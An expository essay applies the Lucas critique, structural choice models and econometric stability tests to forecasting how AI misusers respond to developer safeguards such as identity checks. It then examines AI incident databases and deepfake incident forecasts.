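Lucas thought economists had some hope of predicting how people would respond to a rule that the government had announced and people understood. If policy changed through a series of unexplained decisions, people would work it out only gradually, and he saw no way to predict what they would do in the meantime. He concluded that a government that wants to forecast how citizens will respond must tell them what its policy is. An AI developer has good reasons to keep misusers from learning how its safeguards work, but it could still tell them how long a safeguard will last. For example, it can announce that an identity check is permanent without explaining how the check spots forged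 passports.

### How much the analyst needs to know

Marschak's point that many decisions require only some of the structural parameters applies here too. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, calls this "Marschak's Maxim" and notes that a combination of parameters can be enough, provided the policy in question does not change that combination. Such a combination is often easier to identify than the individual parameters.

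In the model without switching costs, a developer that wants to know the total under a very strict check only needs to know how many people would succeed if its own model did not exist, which is 240. This number depends on the open-weight model's success rate, the effort involved and the spread of gains, but the developer doesn't need to know these separately. The developer might estimate the number from a country where it doesn't offer its model, if fraud there is otherwise similar. It also doesn't need to know exactly how much trouble the check will cause, because the total is 240 for any e above 20.

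The relation in past data may be enough to predict the effect of a small change. *Practical Policy Evaluation* considers a central bank that has to decide whether to move interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point, as it has many times before. Under fairly weak conditions, the bank can find its best decision by applying regression methods to past data. Leeper and Zha (2003) judge whether a change is small enough using a statistic that compares its direct effects with normal past variation. They found that modest changes in monetary policy can have substantial effects without altering expectations much.

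By this standard, raising e from 4 to 5 looks modest, but raising it to 30 does not. When e goes from 4 to 5, the total falls by 10, as the line predicts, but the developer's own count falls by 25 because some people are already switching. Comparing a change with past changes is a useful check, but it can't show whether an alternative becomes attractive just outside the range the developer has tried.

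Choice models also have weaknesses. Heckman describes many structural estimates that varied widely with their assumptions, including some absurd estimates of how taxes and wages affect work. Many economists concluded from a 1986 paper by Robert LaLonde that standard structural methods could not reproduce the results of a job-training experiment. Heckman and Joseph Hotz replied in 1989 that analysts often had not tested the models against data from before the training began, and that the models that passed such tests came close to the experimental results.

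That test would not help the developer much, since the choice model and the straight line both fit the old records perfectly. The case for the choice model depends on evidence outside those records that misusers could use an open-weight model, and on how well the open-weight model would work for them.

### Applying the critique to its own remedy

If a developer can change its rule once, it can change it again, and misusers may expect it to. Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon used this point against the method that Lucas and the economist Thomas Sargent had proposed for evaluating policy. As Grossman (1984) explains in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Lucas and Sargent carefully modelled what people expect under a given rule, but they compared different rules as if people never expected the rule to change. Their method was therefore open to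 the same criticism that Lucas had made of other economists' methods.

Sargent admitted the contradiction but kept the method. He argued that if a model also predicts every future change of rule, policymakers have no free choices left, so there is no point in advising them.

Grossman thought that Lucas and Sargent had confused two questions. One is what would be happening if a different rule had always been in force, which he calls a counterfactual. The other is what will happen if the rule changes now, which is a forecast. In his example, students can study engineering this year or wait. Raising this year's cost by one unit deters 5 students, while raising the expected cost for next year by one unit persuades 3 to start now. If the cost had always been one unit higher, 2 fewer students would start each year. But if the cost rises by one unit today and students expect half of the rise to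 have disappeared by next year, the number falls by 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. An adviser who used the counterfactual as a forecast would predict a fall of 2 instead of 3.5.

For the identity check, the objection applies to the assumption that misusers expect the check to last 12 months. The developer's history is an obvious source for this expectation. If it has introduced and abandoned several checks, misusers may expect the next one to last two months, and about 160 people will succeed in the first month instead of 227. Grossman's remedy is to model the policymaker as also having aims and constraints. An analyst might find, for example, that the developer tends to drop a check when paying customers complain, and that misusers know this.

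The fitted line is still flawed despite this objection, because it ignores expectations altogether. The objection makes the remedy harder to carry out, because the analyst has to explain the developer's behaviour as well as the misusers'.

### Whether gains and substitutes stay the same

The choice model also assumes that the identity check does not change the gains from misuse or the quality of the open-weight model. In *The Limits of Inference with Theory*, a review of a book that defends structural models, Rust warns that there may be no parameters truly invariant to policy.

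The gains from misuse could change because criminals compete. If a safeguard reduces the supply of stolen card numbers, their price may rise, and some people who had given up will find it worth trying again. Gains could instead fall if banks used a year with less fraud to improve their defences.

Open-weight models are even less likely to stay the same. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* put them less than a year behind the leading closed models and found that the gap had shortened. If the open-weight model's success rate rose from 30 to 40 percent, the total number of successes under the strict check would be 340 instead of 240. The check would then prevent only 60 of 400 successes instead of 160, even though the developer had not weakened it. So a forecast that was right when the developer introduced the check could be badly wrong a year later.

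However, not everyone can use an open-weight model for misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, although highly motivated people remain a concern. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), running and adapting the largest models takes expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced groups. If only half of the people in the example could use the open-weight model, the strict check would leave 70 successes with the developer's model and 120 with the open-weight one. The total of 190 is halfway between the line's forecast and the result when everyone can switch.

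The share who can switch may depend on the safeguard. A strict check gives people a reason to look for an alternative, and someone with the right skills may then strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and share it with others who could not have done this. How quickly attackers and defenders find substitutes also matters when a developer decides whether to release a model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) gives a numerical example in which defenders find substitutes much faster than attackers. Releasing the model then adds about 3.7 times as much capability for attackers as for defenders, because the defenders already had most of what they needed.

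Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, explicitly apply the Lucas critique to this kind of change. They model a market in which AI makes misleading or worthless content much cheaper to produce but doesn't lower the cost of good content as much. A tax on low-quality content can correct part of the problem, but it also makes research into producing such content less profitable, so producers shift research toward high-quality content. The tax thus changes the technology that determined the right tax rate, and a fixed rate becomes wrong over time. In this case the response helps the policymaker, whereas misusers who switch to an open-weight model undermine the safeguard. The Lucas critique implies that the old relation may shift, but the direction depends on what people can do instead.

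Zhang and Zhang propose a tax that adjusts automatically. Each period, the government compares an index of information pollution with a target, and raises the tax if the index is too high or lowers it if too low. They say that this "partially" addresses the Lucas critique, which seems right. The adjustment can correct for changes that nobody predicted, but it is also a policy rule, and producers who understand it can plan around it. For example, they might rush out low-quality content before an expected tax increase.

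Zhang and Zhang also simulated a market of 100 producers and 300 consumers. A stand-in for the tax reduced the share of polluted content that people saw from 0.774 to 0.663 and raised welfare by less than 1 percent. The six scenarios they compared did not include the self-adjusting tax, and they did not estimate the simulation's parameters from real markets. The paper shows clearly how to build the critique into a model of AI policy, but it provides no evidence of how strongly real producers would respond.

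### Goodhart's law and performative prediction

Another weakness of an index that sets a tax rate is that people will try to influence it, which is an example of Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the law's original wording, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. If a developer paid its safety staff a bonus for every fall in recorded incidents, the staff could earn the bonus by investigating less, and the count would no longer be a good guide to misuse. The Lucas critique applies even when nobody targets the measure. In the choice model, fraudsters left the developer's AI model because it had become too much trouble to use, and nobody cared what the incident count was.

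Performative prediction is about forecasts that affect what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts an empty road and so attracts drivers to it. A forecast that affects the outcome can still come true. Suppose banks would suffer 300 frauds next month without a warning, and that every two frauds in a published forecast lead them to prevent one. A forecast of 300 would be wrong because only 150 frauds would follow, but a forecast of 200 would be right because banks would prevent 100 of the 300. Economists showed in the 1950s that a published forecast can come true whenever the outcome lies within fixed limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. The Lucas critique, by contrast, would apply even if the developer kept its forecast secret, because misusers respond to the identity check itself.

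The two ideas overlap when the prediction is also the safeguard, as with a filter that predicts which requests are harmful and blocks them. Fraudsters change their requests in response, and the developer retrains the filter on the new ones. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe conditions under which repeated retraining leads to a stable filter, mainly that people don't respond too strongly to each new version. That filter is the best possible for the requests it now receives. It may still be worse than a filter the developer never tried, which would have drawn different requests, and the developer can't tell this from the data it collects.

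## Economic data: when past relations survived a policy change

Economists have had about fifty years to find out how often a policy change breaks a fitted relation, and even the Phillips curve is a disputed case. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) describes how Alan Blinder, Lawrence Klein and others questioned whether changes in people's behaviour explained the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. It also notes that in 2015 the French Treasury still used a model open to the critique, alongside one built to avoid it.

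Most of the early tests found that relations fitted to past data continued to hold after policy changed. Economists disagree about whether behaviour changed little or the tests were too weak to detect the change.

### Super exogeneity

Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard supplied the main concept behind these tests in 1983. They split a description of the data into two parts. One part describes how policymakers set policy, with parameters λ, and the other describes how the outcome depends on policy, with parameters θ. The policy variable is *weakly exogenous* if an analyst can estimate θ properly from the second part alone. It is *super exogenous* if, in addition, θ stays the same when λ changes. Lucas wrote θ as a function of λ, so super exogeneity means that his claim does not hold for a particular relation and a particular set of policy changes. *Exogeneity, Cointegration,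 and Economic Policy Analysis* (Ericsson, Hendry and Mizon, 1998) discusses both properties among the conditions for reliable policy analysis.

The safeguards in the two-equation example fail the first requirement because the developer tightens them in the same month that incidents rise. This is why the regression gave +0.8 instead of −4.

To test for super exogeneity, an analyst first checks that the policy process changed, for instance by estimating the central bank's rule before and after a certain date. If policy never changed, the test can't be run. The analyst then checks whether the fitted relation changed too, either by comparing its coefficients in the two periods or by adding the variables that account for the policy change and seeing whether they improve the fit. If the relation did not change, that is evidence against the critique for this relation. If it did, the critique may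 be right, or something else, such as an oil shock, may have changed the relation at about the same time.

Using British data, Carlo Favero and David Hendry found in 1992 that the relation describing how much money people wanted to hold stayed the same when the process governing the money supply changed. For *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (1995), Ericsson and Irons checked every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's 1976 paper for empirical evidence. They found almost none that supported the critique, and their own test on British money demand went against it. A later review, *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), found conflicting results in the literature, but no support for the critique after discounting models with questionable specifications.

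### Why a test can miss a break

A fitted relation can appear to survive a policy change because there are too few data to show that it shifted. In *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, Lindé (2001) simulated an economy in which the critique was true by construction and quantitatively important. According to Mollick's encyclopedia entry *Lucas Critique*, monetary policy switched unexpectedly halfway through each simulated sample, and Lindé tested whether fitted relations for money demand and consumption differed between the two halves. In small samples, the tests usually missed the break, even though the conditions for finding it were the best possible.

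The developer would face the same difficulty. Suppose that from now on it tightens safeguards twice as much for each further point of capability, so the slope of incidents on capability falls from 5 to 1.67. Capability rises by 2 points a year, and monthly incidents vary randomly around the line with a standard deviation of about 9, as the earlier figures imply. With a standard 5 percent test, even an analyst who knew the old line exactly would have only about a 35 percent chance of detecting the change after one year, and about a 99 percent chance after two. A report after twelve months that the curve had held up would therefore be very weak evidence that the slope had not changed.

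Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, argued that the breaks themselves were often small. Rudebusch simulated an American economy in which people look ahead when they spend and set prices. Each sample covered 30 years under one interest-rate rule and 30 years under another. The rules were based on estimates of how the Federal Reserve set interest rates before and after about 1980. In one pair of estimates, the interest rate rose by 0.81 points for each point of inflation in the early period and by 1.53 points in the later one. Rudebusch fitted a model based only on past values to each half of the sample and tested whether its coefficients had changed.

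A test of this kind should give a false alarm in 5 percent of samples when nothing has changed. Across the simulations with forward-looking behaviour and a change of rule, each repeated 5,000 times, the median detection rate was 6 percent and the highest was 15.8 percent. Breaks were easier to find because the simulated people learned the new rule immediately and the test used the correct date for the switch. The coefficients also changed little in size. For example, the sum of the coefficients on past inflation, a measure of how long inflation persists, varied by no more than 0.18 across the six rules within any one version of the economy.

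The result depended on how strongly spending responds to interest rates. When Rudebusch roughly doubled that response, the highest detection rate rose to 45 percent. Applying the reassuring result to AI misuse is therefore risky, because fraudsters may be able to switch models in an afternoon, while households can't switch central banks. A relation that depends on fraudsters' behavior could shift much more.

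Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, challenged Rudebusch's conclusion. Rudebusch's method needed a stable economy, so the simulations raised the central bank's weakest early responses to inflation to 1.1. Lubik and Surico modelled an early response of only 0.4, which left the economy more volatile. Moving to a stricter rule changed both the coefficients and the size of the random errors. The usual tests assume that the errors are equally variable before and after the change, and they often miss breaks when that variability changes. After correcting for this, Lubik and Surico found that the critique mattered in both simulated and actual American data.

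This considerably weakens the earlier evidence of stability, though a break that a test can detect may still be too small to spoil a forecast.

Structural models have to pass the same tests. *Are 'Deep' Parameters Stable?* (Estrella and Fuhrer, 2000) compared models derived from optimizing behaviour with other models across changes in monetary policy. Rudebusch reports that Estrella and Fuhrer found a significant break in the Federal Reserve's rule just after the third quarter of 1980. A very forward-looking model failed their stability test, although researchers had developed such models in response to the Lucas critique. If a theory misdescribes how people decide, its estimated parameters will reflect the error and may shift when policy does. This could also happen to the model of fraudsters' choices, even if its parameters are called "structural".

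Rudebusch also cautions that a relation that survived past policy shifts may not hold under a policy rule outside historical experience. So the economic record gives a developer some reason to trust its curve when it makes a kind of change it has made before, but little reason when it introduces identity checks for the first time.

### Changes too modest to alter beliefs

Two methods let an analyst predict the effects of some policy changes without a full structural model. The first is Leeper and Zha's modesty test. They separate the *direct effects* of an intervention, which follow if people still believe the old rule is in force, from the *expectations-formation effects*, which follow if people start to believe in a different one. A fitted linear model captures only the direct effects. If these are close to two standard deviations of their normal variation, or larger, Leeper and Zha treat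 the forecast with suspicion.

In Leeper and Zha's simulations, the money supply grows by about 3 percent a year under one rule and 13 percent under the other. People can't see which rule is in force, so they infer it from recent money growth. The simulations compared two ways of adding the same total stimulus. In the first, the central bank exceeded the low-growth rule by two thirds of a typical monthly surprise, every month for four years. People gradually became almost certain that the rule had changed, and their new expectations cancelled nearly all of the direct gain in output. In the second, the bank delivered surprises eight times the typical size for four months and then stopped. People changed their minds quickly but soon changed them back, and after four years the expectations-formation effect on output was about one twentieth as large as in the first case.

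So the size of a single step is a poor guide to whether a forecast is reliable, because it also matters how different the alternative rule is. When the two rules implied money growth of 6.4 and 9.4 percent, closer to American experience, the four-year intervention had almost no expectations-formation effect.

Leeper and Zha then fitted a model to American data and considered the Federal Reserve's choices in September 1990. Holding its interest rate at 8.2 percent for four years would have moved output about seven standard deviations from the baseline, so the forecast was unreliable. A short tightening, to 8.7 percent in October and 8.95 percent from November to January, passed the test. The choice was still important, because the estimated chance of a recession in 1991 was 53 percent with the tightening and 27 percent with the path the Federal Reserve actually took.

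The method assumes that people start with firm beliefs about the current rule. Harrison (2014) recommends the same check for announcements about future interest rates, because estimates may be unreliable if an announcement is likely to change what people believe about policy.

### Building a new rule from past surprises

*What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (McKay and Wolf, 2023) goes further and predicts the effects of a different policy rule. It uses measured responses to several kinds of policy surprise, including news about future policy.

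A small invented example shows the idea. Suppose a developer has measured the effects of two past changes to its filter:

- A surprise tightening by one unit for one quarter prevented 4 incidents in that quarter and none in the next.
- A tightening by one unit that the developer announced a quarter ahead prevented 1 incident before it began, because some people left early, and 5 once it was in force.

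The developer now wants to know what would happen if it tightened the filter by 2 units in both quarters and announced this at the start. Twice the first change plus twice the second adds up to exactly this plan, so the developer can expect to prevent 2 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 10 incidents in the first quarter and 2 × 5 = 10 in the second.

An older method, which Christopher Sims and Tao Zha proposed in 1995, would use a new surprise tightening each quarter and predict 8 and 8. It produces the right path for the filter, but it assumes that every tightening surprises people, when they would know about the later ones in advance under the new policy. McKay and Wolf instead combine all the surprises at the start, so that people's expectations also match the new policy. In the full method, policy can also respond to outcomes, and the analyst looks for the combination of surprises under which the new rule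 holds throughout.

The calculation needs no equations for people's preferences, but it does need three conditions:

1. Effects must be linear, so that doubling a change doubles its effect.
2. Policy must influence people only through the path they expect the policy instrument to follow. This fails if a policy decision also reveals something that the policymaker knows and they don't.
3. The analyst must have measured enough different surprises to reproduce the path that the new rule implies. An arbitrary path over 20 quarters would need 20 of them.

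In practice economists have only a few kinds of policy surprise to work with, so McKay and Wolf choose the combination that comes closest to the new rule. They used two well-known series of surprises in American monetary policy, one with short-lived effects on interest rates and the other with more gradual effects. They could closely approximate several alternative rules for responding to an investment shock, including a target for nominal GDP, but not a rule that fixed the interest rate. They warn that the method is less suitable for policies that change the economy's long-run state, such as a new inflation target.

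### Whether an AI safeguard could meet the conditions

Neither pair of economists wrote about AI, so what follows is an inference from their conditions and not an established result.

A small tightening of an existing classifier could pass the modesty test. In the two-equation example, the developer's unexplained changes to its safeguards have a standard deviation of 1 unit a month, so an extra half unit for one month is well within the normal range. But if the developer adds the half unit every month for 24 months, the effect on total incidents over the period is 0.5 × √24, or about 2.4 standard deviations of its normal variation, which is above the threshold. The developer should then expect some misusers to notice that the filter has become permanently stricter.

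The developer has never varied the identity check, so it can't apply the test, which requires normal variation for comparison.

McKay and Wolf's conditions are harder to meet. Linearity is plausible for a slight tightening that leaves everyone's best option the same. It fails in the choice model once people begin to switch to the open-weight model, at least for the developer's own count. The condition on expectations may hold if fraudsters care only about how often the classifier will refuse them, but it fails if they also learn from a refusal that the developer has discovered their scheme. Central banks publish their interest rates, but developers often keep classifier settings secret, so an analyst may not know what path misusers expected after a past change.

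An identity check would probably break all three conditions. It can make a large group leave at once. It affects people through the risk of prosecution as well as the trouble of getting help, and no combination of past filter changes reproduces that risk. It is also meant to be permanent, so it is more like a new inflation target than a temporary change in interest rates. A developer could predict the effect better by first measuring responses to several small identity requirements, some brief and some announced as lasting, but it would still have to assume that the effect of a full check is proportional to the effects of the smaller ones.

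### Flexible learners

The models that Lucas criticized were mostly simple and linear. A modern neural network can learn far more complicated patterns, so it might learn how people respond to policy without anyone writing down a theory. In the blog post *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, arpitrage and Imas test this with a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. They trained it on data from a simulated economy with many parameter settings, then tested it on settings that were not in the training data.

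The transformer tracked the simulated economy closely. When a sudden shock hit, it generally got the initial direction and rough size of the response right, but its predictions swung back and forth too much afterwards. In forecasting, an older type of linear model had an average squared error about ten times the transformer's, so its typical error was about three times as large. Arpitrage and Imas concluded that such networks weaken the critique in practice for nearby policies but do not eliminate it.

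Critics pointed out that the transformer had received the economy's parameters and shocks as inputs, which no real forecaster has. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, a post on the economics blog whymacro, added that the test settings came from the same distribution as the training settings, and that the transformer did worse when another researcher moved the test settings further from the training settings. Arpitrage and Imas acknowledged the problem with the inputs and ran a version that received only outcomes, which still beat a standard statistical filter.

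Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, ran a harder test, training networks under one policy rule and testing them under another. On new data from the training rule, the networks' errors were between 0.004 and 0.08 relative to the variables' normal variation. The table gives errors under new rules for two of the simulated economies.

| New policy | Type of model | Error after training under the old rule only | Error after training on many simulated rules |
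|---|---|---|---|
| Higher and more persistent government spending | Linear | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| | Transformer | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| Stronger central bank response to inflation | Linear | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| | Transformer | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The spending rule moved the economy into conditions that the networks had not seen, where the transformer did much worse than the linear model. The stricter inflation rule kept the economy within a narrower range than before, so past data remained a fair guide. Xu tuned the networks only modestly and does not claim that these are the lowest errors they could achieve.

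Training on many rules helped a great deal in the spending case, but the test rule fell within the range those rules covered. Xu therefore presents the improvement as evidence that a structural model can help by generating the missing data, not that networks can extrapolate to a rule absent from their training data. The same structural model also generated both the training data and the correct answers. In a real economy, errors in the structural model would pass into the training data.

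In *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, Chib and Tan (2025) used simulated data and real American data to train a network that matched or beat a standard statistical model at predicting which range each economic variable would fall into. But according to whymacro, the network predicted extreme deflation shortly before the largest surge in inflation since the 1980s. The paper tested forecasting, so even a better result would not have shown that the network could predict the effects of a new policy.

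A developer could train a network on every conversation in its logs and still have no example of a fraudster facing an identity check. The developer could add simulated examples from the choice model, but the network's forecast would then depend on the developer's assumptions about the open-weight model. A language model also trained on text about identity checks in banking or online gambling would have some relevant evidence from outside the logs. The developer would still need to find out whether people who misuse AI respond to these checks the same way as people who launder money or gamble under a false name.

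## Incident databases and trend forecasts

Economists who test the Lucas critique can use official statistics on prices, output and unemployment. Nobody compiles comparable figures on AI misuse, so forecasters mostly rely on databases of news reports. A forecast based on these reports can go wrong even if misusers don't respond to policy, because the number of reports can change while the amount of misuse stays the same.

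### How the databases build their counts

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers. Typically, someone submits an article about a harm involving AI, and an editor decides whether it describes a new incident. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, by Isaak Mengesha and colleagues, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Software gathers clusters of news articles about AI, and language models sort them into incidents (where harm occurred), hazards (where harm could plausibly occur) and everything else. The monitor listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 and about 19,533 by early December, an increase of roughly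 24 a day.

Many of these entries have little to do with misuse. Those dated 1 December include a warning that AI could cause global asset prices to collapse and a plan to put a data centre into orbit, both labelled as hazards. The software also groups articles within a four-day window, so a follow-up story a week later may become a second entry for the same event. The OECD calls the collection a monitor of "media discourse" and notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

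The AI Incident Database numbers its records in order, so its growth is easy to follow. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025), a quarterly review by one of the database's editors, covers 101 new numbers for August to October 2025. The next three quarters added 108, 109 and 148, which brought the numbering to 1618 by the end of July 2026. A later record, on the database's *Chatbot developers* page, is numbered 1783.

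Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns against reading the jump from 109 to 148 as a sudden worsening. After seeing reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched back through the local press for earlier cases. Fifteen of the 148 new records concern Kosovo. The batch also includes a backlog of older reports about self-driving cars and chatbots.

Additions like these also change the counts for earlier years. In spring 2026, the AI Incident Database (2026) described Croatian deepfakes (fake but realistic images, videos or voices) from 2023 and 2024 that it had only recently recorded. An analyst plotting incidents for 2023 would therefore get a different curve depending on when they downloaded the data.

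It is also unclear how much harm one record represents. Sidhu and colleagues list the counting of repeated failures, as one incident or many, as an open problem. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate the number of victims each record represents. Their estimate for the 21 records matching deepfake investment scams in 2025 ranged from 23 to 970,166 people in total.

### Use, harm and reporting

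A count of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harmful events per use × share of events recorded

Suppose a developer's incident count rises from 40 to 60 in a year. Use may have doubled while harm per use fell by 40 percent and the share of incidents recorded rose by a quarter. Together, these changes would multiply the count by 2 × 0.6 × 1.25 = 1.5. A safeguard that caused the fall in harm per use would have worked well, even though the count rose by half.

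Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate changes in harm from changes in use in several real cases. Reported crashes of self-driving vehicles in the United States rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while the distance these vehicles drove rose from about 57 million miles to about 187 million. The crash rate therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The mileage is an estimate pieced together from industry figures, but only a large error would reverse the result.

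Chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm show a similar pattern. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the number of responses in the United States that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Conversations on these topics rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a bad response fell from 60 to 33 percent. This estimate is much weaker because it assumes that other chatbots and their users resemble ChatGPT and its users.

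The method works less well for deliberate misuse, because nobody counts attempted frauds the way a car company can count miles. Mengesha and colleagues point out that failed attacks usually go unreported. American complaints about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. Only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, and surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that fewer than 5 percent of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a public body or consumer organisation. Mengesha and colleagues declined to say whether deepfake investment scams or AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms had become more or less successful per attempt.

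An incident database can show the right trend while missing most incidents, as long as it records a constant share of them. If it records 5 percent of frauds every year, its growth rate will be right even though its total is far too low. But the recorded share depends on things that change, such as how interested journalists are in AI, whether victims realise that AI was involved and which countries an editor has been researching. Databases also favour dramatic harms to English-speaking victims over slow or diffuse ones. If misuse moves from celebrity deepfakes that make the news to thousands of small frauds that don't, the recorded share will fall.

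Measuring each type of incident as a share of the total doesn't solve this. An OECD paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), sorts reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Cyberattacks could become more common while their share fell, if coverage of child safety or synthetic media grew faster.

### Press reports and collision reports

California requires every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, by Sophia Abraham and colleagues, used these reports for a rare check on the AI Incident Database, which relies on press coverage. The database recorded between zero and four self-driving incidents a month, while the companies reported up to 22 collisions a month.

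The two series had a correlation of only 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for a two-month delay in press coverage raised this to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant. (The paper describes the overlap as 85 months, although its dates, January 2019 to February 2025, cover only 74.)

Abraham and colleagues also sorted every month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", by the level and trend of incidents. The labels from the two sources agreed in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, is therefore (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

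The kappa makes the database look slightly worse than it is. The database had no incidents in 54 percent of months, and those months received a label that the collision reports never received, so agreement was impossible. In the other 39 months, the labels agreed 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. The database also covers events that the collision reports don't, including incidents outside California, incidents involving cars with a human supervisor, and a case about the navigation app Waze during a wildfire. The low correlation shows that the press-based count is a poor substitute for the official one, but because of these differences it doesn't show that journalists report California's collisions badly.

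The clearest example involves the robotaxi company Cruise, which suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged them 20 feet. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the press-based series averaged 0.37 standard deviations higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, because coverage had surged. That rise was not statistically significant, but an analyst who had only the press reports would have seen no sign that taking the cars off the road reduced collisions. This case involved no misusers who could change their behaviour, so the error came entirely from measurement.

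### The deepfake series

Deepfakes have no equivalent of California's collision reports. Abraham and colleagues took 296 deepfake incidents from the database, covering March 2017 to September 2025. Fewer than 20 of these occurred in the first five years. The average was 6.5 a month from March 2022 onward, and 13.2 a month between February and September 2025.

To separate risk from use and publicity, they fitted this regression:

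log(expected incidents) = a + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃(search interest) + log(exposure)

Here t is time and search interest is the volume of Google searches for "deepfake". Exposure is the number of stars that users of GitHub, a site for sharing code, had given to eight deepfake and voice-cloning tools, with each star losing half its weight every 24 months. Excess risk is the difference between the actual and expected number of incidents, on a logarithmic scale. An algorithm searched for dates when average excess risk shifted.

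Abraham and colleagues found a lasting rise in recorded deepfakes from March 2022. They link it to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but in their appendix they say Roop set off a surge in 2023. When they repeated the analysis with different assumptions about how fast the weight given to stars declines, the main break moved to February 2022 or September 2021. Recorded deepfakes almost certainly became much more common, but the exact date and cause of the rise are uncertain.

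The adjustment also changes the result for recent months. The raw count from February to September 2025 was the highest in the series, yet excess risk was only 0.05 standard deviations above its historical average, because the tools had gained so many stars. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had become less risky relative to the number of tools in use, or whether stars had grown faster than harm.

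This regression resembles the developer's curve, but it does not fit incidents to capability, because stars measure a tool's popularity and a tool can gain stars without getting better at faking a face. News about deepfakes may also lead people to the tools, so incidents could affect stars as well as the other way round. Abraham and colleagues also assumed that doubling exposure doubles incidents, rather than estimating the relationship, and the regression has no term for safeguards.

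Adding a capability score might not help. Capability, popularity and publicity have grown over the same years, so many combinations of coefficients would fit the data almost equally well. An analyst could get a close fit and still not know how many incidents a more capable model would add.

### Three forecasts from one series

Abraham and colleagues used three standard methods to forecast the deepfake count for the 12 months after September 2025.

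| Method | What it mainly extends | Forecast per month | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | The recent level | 8.8 | 5 to 12 |
| Prophet | The recent trend | 16.4 | 12 to 21 |
| Gaussian process regression | Similarity between nearby months | 2.6 | 0 to 6 |

ARIMA predicts each month's change from the previous change and the latest forecast error. Beyond the last month of data there are no new errors to include, so the forecast soon levels off. It settles below the recent average because the model treats part of the 2025 surge as temporary.

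Prophet fits a trend made of straight segments whose slope can change at certain dates, then extends the last segment. Deepfake incidents had risen steeply since 2023, so Prophet predicted that they would keep rising.

Gaussian process regression assumes that months close together have similar counts. Recent months therefore have less influence on forecasts further ahead, which move towards a long-run average. Its forecast of 2.6 incidents a month is close to the average for the whole series, about 2.9, which includes five years with hardly any incidents.

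The highest forecast is more than six times the lowest. Each interval covers only the uncertainty that remains if its method is right, which is why the intervals barely overlap. Abraham and colleagues average the three forecasts to get a central planning figure of 9.3 a month, but recommend planning for several scenarios. That seems sensible, since the average of a rising trend and a return to the distant past doesn't match any particular account of what is happening.

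All of these methods use only dates and past counts, so they give the same forecast whether or not developers introduce identity checks in January 2026. Adding a variable that is 0 before the checks and 1 afterwards would not help, because it would be 0 in every month of the record and the data could not determine its coefficient.

Past safeguards affect the forecasts indirectly. At least 22 laws, platform policies and other measures against deepfakes appeared during the period, and the incident counts already reflect any effect they had. The forecasts therefore extend the existing trend, which could still help an editor estimate how many deepfake reports will arrive next year.

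Later counts are only a rough check on the forecast. Between May and July 2026, the database added 27 records on scams and impersonation, 25 on political influence and 12 on synthetic sexual images, or about 21 a month in total. These categories include incidents without deepfakes, and at least six of the scam records describe events before October 2025, when the forecast period began.

Counting incidents by the date they happened gives a fairer comparison. Judging by their titles, at least 11 of the records added in that batch describe fake images, videos or voices of real people in May 2026, which is within ARIMA's interval and just below Prophet's. Six of the 11 come from Kosovo, though. Without them the count is five, which is within the intervals of both ARIMA and Gaussian process regression, and well below Prophet's. One editor's decision to read the Kosovan press therefore makes as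 much difference for that month as the choice between forecasting methods. Both counts will rise if editors add more incidents from May.

### Policies and the incidents that followed

Abraham and colleagues also examined whether the 22 measures had reduced deepfake risk. They compared average excess risk in the three months before and the three months after each measure, and adjusted the significance tests for the number of comparisons. Excess risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok updated its policies in August 2020 (p = 0.002). It rose by 0.44 after the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI safety that governments signed in November 2023, and by 0.29 after the EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but neither rise was statistically significant.

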